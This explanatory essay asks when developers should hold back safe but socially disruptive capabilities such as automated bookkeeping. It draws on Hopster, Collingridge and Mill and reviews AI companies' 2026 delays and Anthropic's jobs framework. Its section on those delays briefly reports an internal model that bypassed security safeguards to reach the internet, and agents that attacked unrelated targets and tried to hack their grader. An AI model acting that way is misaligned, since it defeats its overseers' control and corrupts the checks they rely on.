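# When should developers withhold beneficial capabilities because they would disrupt society?

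## What does it mean to withhold a beneficial capability because of social disruption?

Developers sometimes have to decide whether to release a safe, effective product that customers want but that would disrupt society. Suppose a firm has built a bookkeeping system that nobody can misuse and that works as well as a human at half the cost. Businesses would save money from the first month, but within a few years most of the hundred thousand bookkeepers in the firm's home country would lose their jobs or take a large pay cut. The firm could release the system now or hold it back to protect the bookkeepers.

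A capability is something a technology can do for its users, such as driving a car, drafting a contract or keeping books. A developer withholds a capability by choosing not to build it, not to release it, to release it late or in stages, or to limit access to it. The bookkeeping firm could abandon the project before the system works, finish the system but use it only for its own accounts, or announce a release date five years away. It could also release the system in stages, with a check between them. For example, it could give sole traders access in the first year, and larger businesses only once most of the bookkeepers who served sole traders have found other work. Withholding in this sense does not include a government ban or a firm's failure to work out how to build the system.

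A high price is a less obvious way to limit access. Suppose a bookkeeper costs an employer $60,000 a year, and a system that can do the same job costs its developer $30,000 a year to run. If the developer charges just above $30,000, almost every employer gains by switching. If it charges $57,000, an employer saves only $3,000, which may not be worth the trouble of reorganising the office, and many will keep their bookkeeper until retirement. Those bookkeepers keep their jobs whatever the developer's motive. But the developer also earns $27,000 on each sale, a 90 per cent markup over its cost, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it set the price to protect bookkeepers or to increase its profit. The motive is also a separate question when a developer withholds a product entirely, since it may do so out of secrecy or fear of lawsuits.

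### Direct harm and social disruption

Most arguments for holding back a technology concern direct harm, meaning injury from malfunction, misuse or loss of control. Social disruption occurs when a capability works as intended but its widespread use upsets livelihoods, institutions or shared practices. A problem counts as social disruption rather than direct harm if it would remain even when every user behaved well and the system never failed.

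Social disruption differs from direct harm because it can remain even when a technology works perfectly. If a system automated bookkeeping, making it more reliable would worsen the disruption, because fewer people would be needed to check its errors. A drug that slowed ageing might have dangerous side effects, which would be direct harm. Even without side effects, pension funds that had planned for twenty years of retirement per member might have to pay for forty. A driverless car that hits a cyclist does direct harm. Perfect engineering would prevent the crash, but taxi and lorry drivers would still lose their work.

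Some products raise concerns about both misuse and social disruption. If a service prepared lawsuits for ten dollars each, some customers would misuse it to harass their neighbours with baseless claims. Even if a filter stopped every one of those claims, the courts would still receive far more sound claims than they could hear, because their staff and procedures are suited to a world in which suing costs thousands. People with urgent cases would wait for years. A developer who delays such a service should be able to explain how much of the delay is due to each problem, because the safety reason no longer applies once the filter works.

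For this question, "behaved well" should mean only that people used the product lawfully, without malice and for its advertised purpose. An employer who dismisses a bookkeeper because software is cheaper meets that standard. If the dismissal counted as bad behaviour, every case of social disruption would be misuse, and there would be no distinction left to draw. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, drew a similar line. It pointed out that analysts had sorted risks into misuse and accidents, and that some dangers fit neither category. One of its examples was AI's possible effects on nuclear deterrence, so problems that remain when everyone behaves well can be much more serious than lost wages.

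Policy proposals already treat direct harm and social disruption differently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that governments should block or reverse the release of the most advanced AI models if they fail high safety standards, much as aviation regulators do with aeroplanes. For job displacement, the loss of work or wages because a machine now does the task, Anthropic offered a policy framework and promised money to support it. AI developers' safety delays in 2026 also concerned direct harm, even where they happened to give workers more time.

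### What disruption upsets

*What are socially disruptive technologies?* (Hopster, 2021) defines social disruption as "the breaking down of a stable societal equilibrium or entrenched state-of-affairs", whether in norms, institutions, concepts, values, practices or relations. The mechanical ventilator, for example, unsettled the distinction between being dead and being alive. Hopster, a philosopher, wanted a concept that reached beyond markets. In business writing, "disruption" usually has Clayton Christensen's narrower meaning, in which a cheaper, simpler product wins customers at the edge of a market and then overtakes the established firms. Small floppy disks upset the computer industry but left social life much as it was.

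On Hopster's account, no technology is disruptive in itself. The effect depends on the society it enters and differs between groups within it. Green energy, for example, disrupts a long reliance on fossil fuels but lets people keep using a lot of energy. Hopster also says a disruption can be good or bad. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), however, argue in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* that disruption always counts against a technology to some degree, because it makes it harder for people to know which norms apply and to act together, though the technology may still bring social and moral progress. They add that some people may have fewer resources for coping than others. The later view fits the bookkeeping case better, because two years of lost income and confusion harm a bookkeeper even if the country ends up richer, and a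 bookkeeper with savings will bear them more easily than one without.

The most visible risk is to wages, including those of people who keep their jobs. Once employers can rent the system for $35,000, few will keep paying $60,000 for the same service, so the remaining bookkeepers will probably earn less. Institutions are at risk because they depend on assumptions, such as how long a pension scheme's members will live or how many people will sue. A new capability can make those assumptions false within a few years, while changing the retirement age or appointing more judges takes legislation.

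People also value some practices for their own sake, and a capability can spoil these even if nobody loses money. Decompilation, which means rebuilding a program's editable source code from the finished program, was one such practice among video game hobbyists. Their website decomp.dev hosted shared tools and displayed each project's progress. A moderately sized game took several volunteers years. Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reported that on 15 October 2026 the site's pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the hobby. Encounter granted that AI, with human guidance and review, speeds the work up considerably. But the progress displays, which had kept volunteers going when each fraction of a per cent took effort, now fed "a hollow numbers game". Radar Digital's *AI game ports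 divide preservation communities* (2026) reported a partial closure, in which the site disabled its public index but will keep records of existing projects.

Other people gained from the same change. Players who want an old game on a new machine, fans who modify games and archivists who fear losing the code can all get what they want sooner, though sometimes in poor condition. Part of Encounter's complaint was that newcomers had the bad manners to copy unfinished human projects, have AI complete them and race to publish. But even considerate users could finish with little effort what used to take a team years, and the team would still have lost much of its purpose. We can't tell from one administrator's account how many volunteers would have stayed if everyone had been considerate.

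Mathematicians could lose their income to AI as well as their pleasure in the work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) described the grief and anger that followed. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas no longer expected to prove any theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, warned about 150 students and academics at Berkeley that the profession they were entering might not exist, and was met with frustration. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs from almost sixty institutions, asking separately about the job market and the long-term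 health of the field. The distinction is useful because mathematicians could stop feeling needed while still being paid, and those who lost their salaries could still do mathematics on their own.

Writers disagree about whether the practice of mathematics itself must suffer. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. If Thurston was right, a machine that proves a theorem leaves much of the job undone. *Many choices lie ahead* (Evans, 2026) argues similarly that a theorem no person hears about adds nothing to human understanding, and that mathematicians need not lose their fascination because computers can help. Evans also worries that gloomy talk from senior figures drives young people away. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch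 (2026) expect the profession to survive by giving less credit for publishing first and more for judgment and explanation.

There are reasons to be less confident. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe "odorless" proofs, which pass a computer's check but give readers little insight into why the result holds. They fear a flood of papers that are correct and new but build nobody's intuition. Evans's reply also addresses a fear of boredom better than it addresses what Aaronson describes, because mathematicians who choose to stay fascinated might still not be needed.

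### Speed and end state

People may object to a disruptive capability because of its eventual effects or because of how fast they arrive, and delay addresses only the objection about speed. Aaronson would still have lost the same thing, only later, if AI had improved at a tenth of the pace. The Berkeley students' complaint is partly about timing, since they had already spent years training for a career that then changed.

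Suppose the bookkeepers' ages are spread evenly over a forty-year career, so that 2,500 of the hundred thousand retire each year. If the system takes over all their work within four years, 10,000 retire and the other 90,000 have to find something else to do. If the change takes forty years and nobody new enters the trade, they can all stay until they retire. Either way, no human bookkeepers remain at the end, so a slower release spares up to 90,000 people a forced change of work but doesn't address the concern of anyone who thinks the country is worse off without human bookkeepers. Few people may think that about bookkeepers, but more may think it about judges. Only a permanent restriction would satisfy them, such as never building an automated judge or never selling one to criminal courts.

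Hopster similarly distinguishes "transformation", a structural change that people cannot easily undo, from "disruption", a mode of change that is rapid, often unexpected and not yet settled in its form. Hopster also gives seven criteria for how disruptive a technology is: the depth of its effects, their range, how strongly people feel about them, their ethical weight, the uncertainty they create, their pace, and how hard they are to reverse. Delay directly affects pace and may reduce uncertainty, but a deep, wide and irreversible change remains so even if it arrives ten years later.

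Delay helps with the speed of disruption only if people use the time to adapt. If the bookkeeping firm waits five years in secret and then releases the system to everyone, bookkeepers get five more years of wages followed by the same shock. Adaptation time is the period in which workers, laws and institutions can adjust before a capability is in full use, and they can hardly adjust to something they have not heard about. With warning, a society might also use the delay to change the end state, for instance by passing a law that guarantees a human judge in every criminal trial, which would answer the objection. In mathematics, some of the adaptation time has already passed. Etingof and Gerovitch think that even if AI progress stopped today, mathematicians could not go back to working in the old way.

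### The Collingridge dilemma

A developer who wants to give society time must also decide when to act, and the British historian of science David Collingridge described in 1980 why this is difficult. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car, whose design or use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution that cars would cause.

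The bookkeeping firm faces the same problem. Before release, it can still decide to withhold the system, but it has to guess whether businesses will dismiss their bookkeepers or give them other work. Ten years later the answer will be obvious, but by then colleges will have closed their bookkeeping courses, experienced people will have retired, and most businesses will depend on the system, so withdrawing it would cause new disruption. Amodei describes a similar problem in AI policy, where good rules would have been hard to design, even if governments had wanted them, because the radical effects had yet to appear and nobody knew exactly what form they would take.

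Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling list the remedies he proposed, including keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing entrenchment, the process by which a society comes to depend on one design. He also wanted people to prefer decisions they could later correct. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, partly supports him. It reviews about forty years of environmental, health and safety regulation and finds the dilemma less disabling than its starkest versions imply. New machines often emit gases that scientists already understand, airlines and nuclear plants build in layers of precaution, and public funders can halt risky research.

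The same article finds that control is harder when the risk depends on how people, firms and governments respond to an invention, and when the technology is diffuse and hard to define, as with artificial intelligence. The article deals mainly with physical risks, but applying it to wages requires only a small further inference. Engineers can test a car's brakes on a closed track, but they can't test there how driverless cars will affect drivers' pay, which depends on employers, unions and legislatures and becomes visible only when many such cars are on the road. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore most severe for effects like social disruption.

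Slow-moving technologies avoid part of this problem. Klowden and Tao give stem cell research as a case in which debate could come before wide use. They think AI has passed that point, and that strict regulation now would burden its good uses more than its wasteful or malicious ones. Developers can use a staged release to try to recover some of the lost time for a particular product. The bookkeeping firm could learn from its first customers whether businesses dismiss staff or move them to other tasks, and it could still stop before the rest of the market relied on the system. But early results can mislead. While only a tenth of employers have access, bookkeepers' wages may hold up because those who lose one job can find another with the remaining nine tenths. Wages may then fall sharply when every employer has access.

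## Have AI developers held anything back for this reason?

AI developers often say that society needs time to adapt, but none of their best-known delays is a clear case of withholding a safe product purely to avoid social disruption. Each time, the developer cited direct harm, such as misuse, weak security or a model acting without permission. A company may still have dropped a project to protect people's jobs without the public knowing, since companies don't have to announce products they decide not to build.

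### GPT-2 and the case for gradual release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in fluent English. It published a small version but withheld the largest because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam in bulk. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was checking only for misuse, so job losses among copywriters would not have stopped the release.

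Four years later, OpenAI did cite society's need for time to adapt, but as a reason to release systems early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and write regulations. He concluded that OpenAI should release a series of increasingly capable systems, so that society would not meet a very powerful one all at once.

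Early release gives people warning, but the warning helps only if they have time to adjust between releases. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra debuted. A legislature can't rewrite its pension or unemployment laws in four weeks, and few workers can retrain in that time.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra itself. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company added safety testing after deciding that the model could reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its preparedness framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI then released the model first to a limited set of organisations.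 Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that this would let businesses fix their vulnerabilities, and compared it with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. The phased release gave businesses time to adapt, but they needed that time only because attackers might use the model.

Later in September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A week after the pause, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh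 against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence also makes a model better at replacing staff, since employers want agents that finish the job, but Jain's objection was to what the model did without permission.

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks, alongside loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. But he said two other developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), which he feared could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the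 "grader" that was evaluating them. Amodei wanted to spend the extra time mainly on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He also said that society must have a say in how people use AI, and he welcomed more time for public debate.

On 30 November Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model, the initial stage of building it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had moved this stage from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quoted Amodei as saying that the delay was "primarily" to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic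 would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by January. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. None is about jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's precautions against future systems are far too weak, but he wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards already solve most of the problems with present systems in practice, "leaving the economic and social impacts". If he is right, the developers' delays do least about the problems that today's models are most likely to cause.

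Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks gives workers very little extra time. Of the hundred thousand bookkeepers in the earlier example, only about 290 would reach retirement in six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial, which it is by his industry's standards, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic delayed a model that did not yet exist, so its customers could go on replacing staff with the Claude models already on sale.

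Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's November essay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to put safeguards in place before each increase. Altman's stated reason was that people must "remain in control of the future". He would let the limits rise as confidence in safety measures grows and as people's capabilities improve.

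This comes closer to social disruption than the reasons for the delays. Suppose a superintelligent system never malfunctioned and everyone used it lawfully, but voters and officials gradually left every serious decision to it. People would lose control of their institutions, and a limit on the system's intelligence might prevent that. The proposal would do much less to protect jobs, because a system no cleverer than a competent bookkeeper could take over bookkeeping while staying far below the limit.

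### What Anthropic proposes for jobs

Amodei has warned publicly about job losses since at least May 2025, when he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026 he called AI a general substitute for human labour. By May he sounded calmer, suggesting that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10 per cent and become about ten times as productive, but in June he warned of job losses again.

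His company published its policy response that month, the *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which matches its proposals to three levels of unemployment in the United States.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Slower rollout of AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants | Tax credits for firms that keep staff and move them to new roles |
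| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out | Government rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; perhaps a basic income, public investment funds and new taxes on capital or AI use | No new measure |

Anthropic also wants better data, including mandatory reports from AI companies, including Anthropic, on how customers use their models and what happens to the workforce. Most of the plan therefore consists of data collection, transfers and taxes. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* described a similar mix of proposals in the economic part of Amodei's June essay: better tracking of job losses, incentives to slow or reduce displacement, and a universal basic income if demand for labour fell more permanently.

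Slower rollout becomes a serious part of Anthropic's plan only if unemployment reaches about 10 per cent. If disruption then exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, the company would support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement". It insists that these apply to every firm, arguing that a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

Anthropic did not specify which firms would have to slow down. Governments could limit how quickly employers dismiss staff after adopting AI, or make developers release models in stages. In the summary published with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic wrote of "incentivizing firms to manage displacement gradually", which fits employers better than developers. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, from a newsletter on AI economics, interpreted the plan as conditional support for slowing AI development. That goes further than Anthropic's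 wording, which concerns rollout, because a developer could keep training better models at full speed while employers adopted the existing ones slowly.

The 10 per cent trigger would also come late. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 per cent would put roughly 8.5 million more people out of work before the stronger measures began. By then many employers would depend on AI, which would make it harder to control, as Collingridge described. Windfall Trust suggested that hiring would be a better measure, because it falls early and because the unemployment rate would not count the many affected people who left the workforce or never entered it.

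*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's own institute, points to another weakness in the trigger. It models the American economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. It gives no probabilities, because the scenarios are meant to show what different assumptions imply. Under substantial change, output is 8.3 per cent higher than it would be without AI, while employment in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) falls by about 4 per cent. Total unemployment is only 4.6 per cent. Under extreme change, total unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9 per cent.

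Unemployment passes 10 per cent only in the extreme scenario, and even that result depends on how slowly wages fall. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with wages that adjust freely, cognitive workers' pay ended up 42 per cent below its path without AI, but total unemployment was just 3.1 per cent. Employers kept their office staff because they could pay them far less. A government watching only the unemployment rate would miss that loss of pay. Anthropic also asks governments to watch wages and several other signals, but it uses unemployment as the main trigger and names no wage level that should lead to a slower rollout.

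Korinek and colleagues end by listing ways to share the gains from AI: retraining, income support, universal basic capital or income, and "others not yet designed". They do not list slower release. They also note that AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly muted so far, which could mean that change will be modest or that extreme change is just beginning. A developer who held back a model to protect jobs in 2026 would therefore have been acting mostly on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's researchers had already seen their models break rules.

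Anthropic's own commitments on jobs are $350 million in funding, pledged alongside the framework, and help for its business customers. Of the funding, $200 million will pay for research and trials of public policies, and $150 million for a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. The company also offers its business customers training and encourages them to redeploy staff. The framework includes no promise to hold back a model if job losses rise.

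The company was willing to slow down alone for safety, although Lotz noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of such delays. Treating jobs differently has a reasonable explanation. A developer that spends six more weeks on alignment gets a safer model even if its rivals carry on, but if the bookkeeping firm holds back its system and a rival sells one, the bookkeepers lose their work anyway. The explanation is weaker for a developer with a lead, because its delay protects workers until somebody catches up, though Amodei estimates that an American rival would usually do so in only a few months.

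Timing also matters differently for jobs than for alignment. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Governments could have used it to prepare for disruption to jobs by starting on two measures that Anthropic wants, neither of which requires a powerful model to study. One is opening investment accounts before disruption is visible, because savings take years to grow. The other is modernising the state systems that pay unemployment benefits, many of which were overwhelmed by the volume of claims during the pandemic.

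### Amodei's remarks in December

Amodei may since have gone further. On 7 December, the Chinese financial news service Gelonghui (格隆汇) reported in *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026) that he had said AI deployment may need to slow down because of the risk to jobs. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported a weaker claim, that employment risks could affect how fast the United States deploys AI. The Chinese wording makes the remark a recommendation, while the English could be only a prediction, for instance that worried voters will obstruct deployment. Neither outlet named the original interview, and both reports are only a few sentences long, so they are weak evidence that Amodei would now slow deployment before unemployment reaches 10 per cent.

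Both outlets reported that Amodei opposes a pause by the American industry alone. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that he would support a pause only if it were a global freeze on frontier development that included China and that others could verify. According to 格隆汇, he thought such an agreement extremely unlikely but worth attempting. In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he presented slower development as a way to gain time for safety research. So he seems to connect jobs with the pace of deployment and safety with the pace of development, as Anthropic did in June.

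### Slower, faster or differently

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that if it had been up to him, developers would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer. They would have used the time for more projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and might have cured cancer. Office workers would have had some years before their employers got chatbots, and patients might have benefited sooner. But Hassabis was describing which uses of AI he would have put first, and the industry had already chosen differently.

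At OpenAI, Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in a note titled *Built to benefit everyone* that automating everything is not their goal. TechRadar reported that the note also included plans to build an automated AI researcher and to accelerate the economy. Someone could want a future with plenty of human work and want to reach it quickly without contradiction, but workers whose jobs change along the way would have less time to adjust.

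The founders of Mechanize, a start-up launched in 2025, want to speed up automation rather than hold it back. Their company builds simulated workplaces in which AI models can practise office and software tasks, and its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. They argue that full automation will come whatever any one company decides, and that hastening it is good because it would make people much richer. If they are right that it is inevitable, no developer can save an occupation permanently, but a developer might still affect how quickly it disappears and therefore how many people have to change careers.

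Some researchers want to treat job loss as a safety problem. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty criticize the field for concentrating on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic risks while overlooking people's livelihoods. Their main remedies are support for workers in transition and a licensing system that would pay people whose work developers use to train models. Treating job loss as a safety problem therefore need not mean holding products back.

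A slowdown designed for safety could also do almost nothing to reduce disruption. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a plan in which the United States and China verifiably slow AI development by capping and trading access to computing power. Windfall Trust explained that the plan's core goal is to avoid recursive self-improvement, and that it would allow broad use of AI outside the riskiest areas. The group projects that the economy would grow by 50 per cent in 2032 under this plan. Critics doubt that businesses would adopt AI so quickly. But at that rate an economy doubles in under two years, which is less time than many people need to train for a new occupation.

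## What is owed to those who lose from a new capability?

When software replaces bookkeepers, they lose their work and other people pay less for the same service. Nobody has cheated or threatened the bookkeepers, and the country may be richer overall, but they might still have a claim to protection from the loss or to compensation after it. Of the two, only a claim to protection would give a developer a reason to wait, as long as somebody pays any compensation owed.

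### Mill on fair competition

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill denied that people have a right to protection from fair competition. He held that society may interfere with someone's conduct only if it damages the interests of others, but that such damage does not always justify interference, because people often cause loss to others while pursuing a legitimate aim. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from others' failure. Mill thought humanity does better when people can pursue their aims undeterred by such losses. He concluded that society "admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared them, and should step in only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

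The bookkeeping firm passes this test because it wins customers only by offering them a better deal. If losing competitors could block a cheaper rival, medieval copyists could have stopped the printing press.

Mill's conclusion does not settle whether people with no right to be spared a loss have a claim to help afterwards, or whether a developer who would do no wrong by releasing a product has a good reason to wait. Mill also treated selling goods as a social act that society may regulate. He thought restrictions on trade were wrong "solely because they do not really produce the results" that people want from them. So the seller's liberty would not rule out a delay that protected workers without sacrificing too much. Mill did object, on the buyer's behalf, to measures meant to keep a product out of reach.

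### Losses through prices

Economists make a parallel argument about pecuniary effects, which are losses or gains that reach people only through changed prices and wages. If bookkeepers' pay falls by a dollar an hour, their employers save the same dollar that the bookkeepers lose, so the losses and gains cancel. Factory smoke is different, because nobody receives what the neighbours lose.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explained why pecuniary effects normally cause no inefficiency. The transfers between buyers and sellers cancel, and people who work or buy slightly less in response to a small price change lose almost nothing from that adjustment because they were already nearly indifferent to making it. But this result assumes complete markets, in which people can insure against every event that matters to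 them. They showed that without such markets, price changes affect welfare in ways that do not cancel, and some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off.

Suppose a machine will take over either bookkeeping or translation, and nobody knows which. People in the trade it takes over will earn $30,000. People in the other trade will have the equivalent of $70,000, because they can buy the automated service cheaply. Beforehand, members of both trades would sign a contract under which the winners pay the losers $20,000, so that everyone is certain of $50,000. If nobody offers that contract, they all bear a risk that they would have paid to avoid. Private insurers have reasons not to offer it, because the people who know their jobs are in danger would be the most eager to buy, and the insurer would have to pay a whole trade at once. Lee Hsien Loong and Richard Zeckhauser made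 the general point in the title of a 1982 paper, *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim is a right to payment if a particular event happens.

Borrowing could replace some of the missing insurance, but displaced workers often can't borrow. Hazra and colleagues point out that standard theories expect people to borrow in lean years and save in good ones, but that job insecurity and a lack of ready money can prevent this. A bank is unlikely to lend a dismissed bookkeeper three years' living costs to train as a nurse, with only future wages as security. Insecurity also harms people who never lose their jobs, because they spend less in case they do.

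This weakens the economists' version of Mill's argument, but it does not show that developers should wait. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that a helpful tax or subsidy exists. They considered only small changes and set aside the politics of introducing such a tax or subsidy. Public insurance would address the problem more directly than delay. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) recommends that governments design and test wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. If nobody provides that insurance, delay is a substitute for it.

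### What people were led to expect

Bookkeepers may reply that Mill's disappointed examination candidates knew they might fail, while bookkeepers took out mortgages and raised families believing their work would last. Philosophers call an expectation legitimate if others ought to fulfil it or make up for not doing so.

Brown argues in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* that an expectation about what a public agency will do is legitimate if the agency was responsible for creating it and the matter was the agency's to decide. The agency might create the expectation intentionally, by making a promise; negligently, by failing to warn people that a long-standing practice is about to change; or even inadvertently, by having let people enjoy a benefit in the past. An expectation that rests only on a person's own "unilateral leap of faith" is not legitimate.

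Under this account, most bookkeepers would have no claim, because no agency decides how many bookkeepers a country employs. But a few might have one. Suppose a finance ministry trains bookkeepers for its own offices and keeps enrolling students without telling them that it plans to automate those offices next year. The students could fairly say that the ministry led them to expect jobs it knew would not exist.

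The political theorist Fergus Green is more sceptical. His *Who should get what when governments change the rules* (2019) examined what governments owe to people who lose from new laws, such as coal workers, and found theories of legitimate expectations inadequate. The E-International Relations chapter *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* presents three objections that Green made later and tries to answer them.

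Green's main objection is that an expectation binds other people only when it comes from a norm of a practice they share. Two housemates who take turns cooking on Fridays can expect each other to turn up. In a philosophers' example, the housewives of Königsberg set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk, but they had no grounds for complaint if he stayed at home to read. Green thinks that governments and the people they regulate share no practice like the housemates'. The chapter replies with the example of a person who assures a friend that it will not rain, solely to avoid postponing a trip. That person is answerable for the friend's ruined clothes, although the two share no practice about weather forecasts.

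Green also objects that officials would have to find out what huge numbers of people had expected, which would be expensive and intrusive. The chapter would instead have people bring and prove their own claims. Finally, Green argues that legislatures exist to change laws, so nobody can reasonably expect a law to last forever. The chapter answers that people can still reasonably expect it to last some years.

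These replies work better for the oil companies the chapter discusses than for bookkeepers. Governments encouraged those companies to invest by giving them exploration licences and subsidies. Most bookkeepers, like the housewives of Königsberg, relied on a pattern that nobody had promised to maintain.

The chapter's own view rests on a duty not to wrongfully harm others by creating false expectations. A developer would breach that duty if, for example, the bookkeeping firm told a college that its system was ten years away while planning to sell it in two. The firm would then owe something to the students who enrolled as a result. But when the change itself is just, people would be owed only the costs of relying on the false expectation, not the benefits they had hoped for. A student who paid $20,000 in fees and gave up $50,000 in wages could claim $70,000. A 55-year-old who trained thirty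 years ago recovered those costs long ago and could claim almost nothing, despite having the least time to start again.

A developer can also avoid such claims by warning people, without delaying a capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 about the risk to entry-level office jobs, so people who began training for those jobs afterwards would find it hard to argue that the company had misled them.

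Green's own theory better fits the case of the 55-year-old bookkeeper. Green considers people's wellbeing as well as fairness, and proposes a middle way between compensating losers in full and leaving them to bear their losses. The aim is to give people the time and abilities they need to adapt. On that view, the bookkeeper has a strong claim to extra time whether or not anyone made a promise. But Green wrote about governments that change the law, so applying the theory to a company that launches a product requires a further argument.

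### Losing one contest or losing every contest

The losers in *On Liberty* can usually try again. A candidate who fails one examination can sit another, and a shopkeeper who loses customers to a rival can look for work in a different trade. This helps explain why competition might serve everyone's interests in the long run, since the same person loses some contests and gains from many others. The argument is weaker if a technology removes most of the alternatives at once.

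In a chapter on machinery in *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill described a landowner who spends 2,000 quarters of corn (a quarter was a measure of grain) a year on labourers, who produce 2,400. The landowner then spends half of that capital on a permanent improvement to the land. The land now yields only 1,500 quarters a year, but it needs only 1,000 quarters' worth of labour, so the annual profit rises from 400 to 500. The improvement makes business sense for the landowner, but it halves the labourers' total pay and reduces the country's annual output by 900 quarters.

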